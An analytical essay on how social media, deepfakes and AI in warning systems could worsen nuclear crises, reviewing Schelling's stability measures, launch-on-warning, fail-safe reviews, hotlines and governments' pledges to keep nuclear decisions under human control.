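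*Escalation by Tweet* (Williams and Drew, 2020) examines how social media could make a nuclear crisis worse. According to King's College London, the project behind it held a workshop in May 2019 for experts and practitioners from several countries, including Russia, China and the United States. It also ran two crisis simulations, in May 2019 and May 2020. Three groups of master's students played the first, with experts leading the discussion, and the researchers used it to refine the second.

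Williams and Drew concluded that escalation now resembles a complex web more than a ladder. A minister's post, a journalist's misreading of it and an angry public can all affect the crisis at once, whereas on a ladder two governments take turns to raise the stakes. Axios' *Tweeting our way to a nuclear war* (2020) reports their view that Twitter's speed, informality and openness make misunderstandings more likely. Simulations like these help find possible paths to escalation, but a few groups of students cannot show how often real governments would follow them.

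A public post can also help a government bargain. Global Policy's *Nuclear Policy Remains a Strategic Decision, Despite Tactical Tail-Twisting on Twitter* argues that public bargaining is quick and credible and forces the opponent to respond. It is credible partly because of audience costs, which make it harder for a leader to withdraw a threat made in front of millions of people. That helps if the opponent gives way, but otherwise it leaves both leaders with fewer ways out.

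Governments can combine threats with disinformation. In October 2022, Russia accused Ukraine of planning to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises Polina Sinovets's argument that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to support the accusation. In her view, he wanted to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance and so deter Ukraine from attacking 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops as they withdrew across the Dnipro river. A false accusation like this can deter even if nobody in Kyiv or Washington believes it, because it suggests that the accuser may be considering a nuclear strike.

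### How well governments can resist deception

No known nuclear alert has resulted from a deepfake. Sceptics can plausibly attribute this to nuclear powers having secret intelligence, their own sensors and ways to talk to each other, and to people learning to discount dramatic claims in wartime. For example, a fake video of an American aircraft carrier burning after an Iranian attack spread as new footage in September 2026, though it had been online since at least March, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026). The US Navy could check whether it had lost a carrier without relying on fact-checkers.

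Freedman and Williams examine state information campaigns in four settings, including the India–Pakistan crisis of 2019, and ask whether social media has changed strategic affairs much so far. Careful journalists could learn a good deal despite the many fakes about Iran. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes open-source analysts who identified closed airspace and a slowdown of oil tankers near the Strait of Hormuz.

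The absence of any known alert caused by a deepfake is still fairly weak evidence of safety, because convincing fakes are recent and nuclear crises are rare. If a fake had a 20 per cent chance of causing an alert in each of five crises, the chance of seeing no alert would still be about one in three. Governments might also keep such an alert secret. The 2008 hoax got past some of the protections that sceptics rely on. Pakistan had an intelligence service and diplomats in Delhi, but its air force still went on alert, and the situation took about a day to calm down.

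The sceptics' argument is strongest for the last few minutes before a nuclear decision. During a missile warning, officers look at data from satellites and radars, and a viral video would be unlikely to reach the president or outweigh that data. A fake is more likely to do harm in the preceding days, when it can make leaders more suspicious or help start a conventional fight. Governments then have hours or days to correct it, though the suspicion may outlast the correction.

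### Whether AI can detect fakes fast enough

Software can examine a recording much faster than a fact-checker can write an article. NewsMeter's *Pakistan's General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets* describes a test of the Chaudhry deepfake with seven automated audio classifiers, five of which returned a high confidence score for synthetic audio. That result gives a newspaper good reason to wait before publishing, but an official in a crisis would also have to decide how to interpret the results from the other two classifiers.

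Detectors can also mistake genuine recordings for forgeries. Suppose analysts receive 1,000 recordings, of which 100 are forged. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the forgeries but also flags 5 per cent of the genuine recordings will flag 90 forgeries and 45 genuine recordings, so a third of its warnings will be wrong. If one of the 45 is a rival leader's offer to stop fighting, the detector has made the crisis worse. It also misses ten forgeries, which may seem more trustworthy because they passed the check.

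The most common kind of false footage in May 2025 was genuine video with a false caption, such as the video of the Philadelphia plane crash. A detector of AI-generated material would not have helped with such footage. Software that searches for earlier copies of an image would work better, and it can also expose some AI forgeries, such as the picture in the *Tehran Times*. That picture matched a Google Earth image from 10 February 2025, down to the positions of parked vehicles. With a large enough archive, a computer could find such a match within seconds.

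Chatbots have a poorer record. Many X users asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to check claims about the India–Pakistan fighting, but ISD found that Grok could not keep up and verified some claims only days later. More capable models will compare sources better, but they cannot supply facts that governments are hiding. India did not confirm that it had lost any fighter jets until June, almost a month after the fighting began, so no chatbot could have settled whether it had in May.

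Officials may not need to analyse the recording of a phone call or voicemail. Pakistan's procedure for calls like the one in 2008 already required staff to write down the number and the message, consult the foreign ministry and the Indian mission, and then call back. Zardari's staff skipped all of these steps because tension was so high after Mumbai.

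## Measures that give leaders more time

Any measure meant to slow a nuclear crisis can fail as Pakistan's call-back procedure did in 2008, because leaders have to follow it when they are most afraid. The most useful measures either take effect before a crisis starts or work between governments that do not trust each other.

Some of the proposals would reduce the fear of a disarming strike by securing nuclear forces and limiting drones. Others would give leaders more time to decide by changing launch rules, communications and sensors. Safety reviews, hotlines and rules of conduct would help to contain errors.

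### Forces that can wait

Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, proposed designing nuclear forces to be good at waiting out a crisis and punishing an attacker afterwards, but not at starting a war. He accepted that this could cost more than existing policy. The approach also puts protecting weapons ahead of protecting people, so supporters of disarmament regard it as second best. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, the UN General Assembly reminds readers that reducing nuclear risk is no substitute for disarmament.

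Schelling argued that worry about surprise attack can be a reason to allow more missiles, not fewer. Suppose a state needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target.

| Missiles the state has | Attacking missiles needed to leave only 100 | Attackers per target |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 400 | 800 | 2 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 3 |

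If a treaty limited both sides to 200 missiles with one warhead each, either could cut the other's force to the minimum, but neither could if the limit were 400. If each missile carried four warheads, a side with 400 missiles would need only 200 of them for the attack. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026 (Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). Negotiators who wanted its successor to discourage surprise attack would have to consider the number of warheads on each missile as well as the number of missiles.

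Satellites can count silos and submarines under construction, but they can't show how a government intends to use them. Schelling noted that a missile submarine can serve as a hidden reserve or approach the enemy's coast to attack with little warning. He also saw that proving how many weapons a state has may reveal more than it can safely show. An inspector who can find every mobile launcher could tell an attacker where to aim. The General Assembly hopes that AI will help verify disarmament, but software that counts launchers well would also help an attacker target them.

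### Keeping drones away from submarines and bases

In 1960, Schelling thought the superpowers already followed some unwritten rules. Their patrolling bombers stayed behind lines that the other side could recognise, and neither country harassed the other's strategic forces or jammed its military communications. He thought similar zones might develop for submarines. Rules like these could now keep uncrewed vessels out of the waters around submarine bases, or forbid them to trail missile submarines anywhere.

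A zone would be easier to observe than a ban on trailing. Schelling argued that unwritten limits have to be simple, and preferably all-or-nothing, because each side has to recognise them from the other's behaviour. "No uncrewed vessels within 100 km of the base" would meet this standard, but "no armed vessels that follow a submarine too closely" would not, because outsiders can't see whether a drone is armed. Both rules would be hard to enforce under water. A government that complained about a drone following its submarine would also confirm that the drone had found it.

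Zones would protect Russia and China more than the United States, because Russian and Chinese submarines can stay near home while American submarines use the open ocean. American strategists who want to be able to destroy enemy nuclear forces, such as Lieber and Press, would have reason to object. To offset such imbalances, Schelling proposed negotiating several measures together, so that a side that gained from one would give something up on another. The United States might accept a zone around China's base on Hainan, for example, in return for limits on Chinese drones near American bases in the Pacific.

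A zone around land bases would have done little to stop Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers, because the drones took off from trucks inside Russia. It would not stop hobbyists either. If rival governments respected the zone, guards could more safely assume that a stray drone was harmless, but an attacker could exploit that assumption.

Governments could also reduce entanglement by giving nuclear forces their own satellites and communications. This would be expensive, and a rival could not tell from a satellite's appearance which forces' messages it carried. If Kroenig and Massa are right that mixed forces deter attack, separating them could also weaken deterrence. A promise not to attack early-warning satellites would be cheaper. Everyone would notice if a state broke it, but only after the satellites had been lost.

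### Ending reliance on launch on warning

*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) argues for changing American procedure, partly to keep presidents from being pushed into hasty retaliation. The most direct change would be to stop planning to fire silo-based missiles before an attack lands. A president could then rely on submarines and would no longer face the deadline of about seven minutes. A September 2026 editorial from the Arms Control Association urges nuclear states to move away from prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

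The main objection to this promise is that it would weaken deterrence. An attacker who was sure that the missiles would stay in their silos could plan to destroy them there. The United States would lose fairly little, because its submarines would survive. Russia keeps a larger share of its warheads on land, so the same promise would weaken its deterrent more.

The promise would also be almost impossible to check because, as Schelling said of warning systems, inspectors can't observe how long a government would wait to be sure. The other side couldn't punish a breach afterwards, as it could with an ordinary treaty, because a breach that mattered would lead to nuclear war. Software doesn't solve this problem, since a government could program its warning system to require agreement between two independent sensors, show inspectors the code, and change it that evening.

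An agreement between two nuclear rivals to respond more slowly is less attractive when other countries also have nuclear weapons. Schelling compared the rivals to armed watchmen who patrol the same building. Both would be safer if they were slower to shoot on sight, but each has less reason to agree if he might also meet a burglar. China might accept a slower response to American missiles but still want to respond quickly to another country's missiles.

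Physical changes are easier to see. De-alerting means making weapons slower to launch, for instance by storing warheads away from missiles, as China is thought to do. This becomes dangerous when a crisis makes governments want to put the warheads back. Suppose one state needs 12 hours to refit its warheads and its rival needs 24. If both start at once, the faster state will have armed missiles 12 hours before its rival, so the slower state has a reason to start early. The difference would matter much less if both kept a few armed submarines at sea.

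### Better communications and sensors

Countries cannot see whether a rival is keeping a promise about how it will interpret warnings, so Schelling preferred changes to equipment, such as helping to pay for a rival's warning system. He even imagined the superpowers building observation posts on each other's soil. Such measures require little trust, because a rival with fewer false alarms is usually less dangerous whatever its intentions.

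Leaders have one less reason to decide before an attack lands if their communications can survive it. Those communications need protection from hackers and separate routes, so that they don't all fail together as American links did in 1961. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) warns that cyberattacks could affect both nuclear weapons and the systems that detect incoming missiles. The equivalent precaution for sensors is to keep some direct readings separate from the merged assessment, so that an intruder who corrupts the assessment does not corrupt every reading.

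These improvements are less controversial than changes to launch rules, but a rival could still object. Command bunkers and radio links that would survive a first strike would also help a government keep fighting a war it had started. Schelling warned that technical judgements go out of date quickly. A satellite that both sides welcome as a source of warning may look like an aid to targeting a year later, and better image-recognition software alone could cause that change.

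### Reviews, hotlines and rules for uncrewed ships

Fail-safe reviews look for faults before a crisis exposes them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews meant to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use as unlikely as possible. It argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as the belief that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately. Few people are qualified to conduct the reviews, since developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

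A reviewer could show a warning crew a false attack produced by the merging software and time how long the crew took to ask for the original sensor readings. A government could do this without waiting for its rivals. But it would be very unlikely to publish the results, because they would reveal its weak points, so other countries would know only that a review had taken place. The Arms Control Association's editorial also proposes talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. For example, a firebreak might prevent targeting software from listing an early-warning radar as a target. Rivals could discuss the designs but would have the usual difficulty checking whether anyone had installed them.

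Hotlines help once an error has happened. Schelling thought the telephone line itself was the easy part, and wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to agree beforehand on who would call whom and what evidence each would need to believe that an alarm was false. A government that had launched an attack would also phone to deny it, so a denial alone is weak evidence. He therefore suggested stationing Soviet observers around the United States, where they could see that no attack was under way and report home through channels Moscow trusted. Many governments would object to hosting a rival's observers near their bases.

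Such checks could take hours, so they would suit a dispute over a missing submarine far better than a missile warning. Calls between leaders also help only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Notice of missile tests and space launches can prevent an alarm altogether, but only if it reaches the radar operators. Norway gave notice of its 1995 rocket launch, but it did not reach Russia's operators.

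Horowitz and Scharre have proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement for encounters between machines. It is modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The two navies had been harassing each other's ships, sometimes causing collisions. The 1972 agreement required ships to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and refrain from mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. Officers from both navies met regularly to discuss incidents. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet.

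A version for autonomous systems could require uncrewed vessels to identify themselves, keep a minimum distance from other ships and withdraw if rammed. In the imagined crisis in the South China Sea, the withdrawal rule might have prevented the exchange of torpedoes. These rules have the great advantage of covering behaviour the other side can see rather than software settings it can't. A ship's crew can measure how close a drone came and film whether it turned away.

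The method works much less well under water, where the most dangerous encounters for nuclear forces would take place and where a navy may not want to admit it was present. Governments that harass foreign vessels to keep them away would also lose that option. China has long objected to American surveillance near its coast, and might regard traffic rules for surveillance drones as permission for them to be there.

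### What governments have promised about human control

Diplomacy has concentrated on a simpler commitment, which is to keep nuclear decisions under human control. *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, found no dedicated framework for governing AI in nuclear weapons and noted that existing initiatives mostly concern human control. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea have endorsed that principle in some form. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements, which differ in important ways.

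| Who and when | Key wording | Does it cover the information behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes |
| US Congress, defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
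| China, November 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility", with weapons "under human control" | Not explicitly |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | No |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 (unofficial translation) | Human judgement and involvement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

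Britain promised in June 2022 that, however it used AI, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over nuclear decisions and urges every nuclear state to endorse it. Russia opposes putting that phrase into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it.

The word "informing" makes the biggest difference, because a promise of human involvement in informing a decision covers the warning a leader receives. The Biden–Xi statement would allow a machine to write the whole assessment, provided a person then decided. But it is the only one of these statements that two nuclear rivals made together, and Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call it a valuable first step. Congress's provision is a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle,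 and it does not ban any particular system.

The American and Russian statements of 2026 come from national reports for that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. France referred to its 2022 commitment in its report. Each government described its policy in its own words, and according to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

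AI is spreading through the organisations that support nuclear decisions. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission because it helps analyse large amounts of data. Scharre and Depp wrote in June that putting AI into nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" to other Pentagon uses, such as planning and intelligence analysis. Both accounts can be right, because an intelligence tool can influence a nuclear decision without being part of the nuclear command system.

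Most countries want firmer commitments. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (UN General Assembly records). The resolution demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems, and urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming that AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against it, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

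The United States voted against the nuclear text, although it was close to stated US policy. It also objected to a broader resolution on military AI, which it feared would lead towards "a global governance regime" (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The same worry may explain its vote on the nuclear text. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called on nuclear states to ensure human control, but all nine nuclear states had boycotted the conference (95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

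Talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly too. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The talks work by consensus, so one country can stop an agreement. Even a strong treaty might not help missile submarines much, because the negotiators are mainly concerned with machines that kill without human control, and even an unarmed drone can frighten a submarine's owner.

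In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep a promise of human control over nuclear weapons. They think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet Perimeter system as a precedent.

### Three minutes and one machine assessment

A leader who has three minutes to accept or reject a single computer assessment is formally in control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's article on fail-safe reviews questions how much control leaders really have if they rely on AI assessments, or have so little time that they must. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" does not help much, because it describes weapons that need an operator to select and authorise each target but does not cover where the operator's information came from.

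One way to measure human control is to test whether the person's judgement improves the result. Suppose an officer takes part in 100 drills, of which 20 simulate false alarms and 80 simulate real attacks. An officer who accepts every alarm doesn't improve on the machine's result. One who rejects ten at random does no better, because on average eight of those ten will be real attacks. With more time and direct sensor readings, the officer might reject 16 of the false alarms and only two of the real ones. A government could run such drills with and without the extra minutes to find out how many its officers need, though it would be harder to persuade a president to do 100 drills.

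Leaders need enough time to receive the result of at least one independent check. Some of their information should come from outside the software that processed the first warning, because advisers who have all read the same AI summary do not offer independent opinions. Someone on the call should also know how the warning software can fail.

Leaders already have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. An American president need not consult anyone, and nobody can lawfully block the order, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017). The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* finds that a single leader seems to hold this power in practically every nuclear-armed state. But leaders may lack the practical freedom to wait, which depends on having forces that will survive the delay. Similarly, warning officers need permission to report that they don't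 believe a warning system's alert.

A country could require a second person to agree to any launch. This would guard against a reckless leader, but it could weaken deterrence because an attack might kill or cut off either person. If officers have a 90 per cent chance of reaching each person in time, and the chances are independent, they will reach both only 81 per cent of the time. This drop matters much less if the country can retaliate a day later, because officers then have time to find a replacement.

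The General Assembly mentioned "shortened action and response windows" among its reasons for concern but did not demand a minimum decision time, and none of the national pledges sets one. A government could set its own minimum, for example by ruling out any nuclear launch until warheads had exploded on its territory. Its rivals could not verify this rule and might not believe it, but it would still protect the government from acting on its own false alarms.
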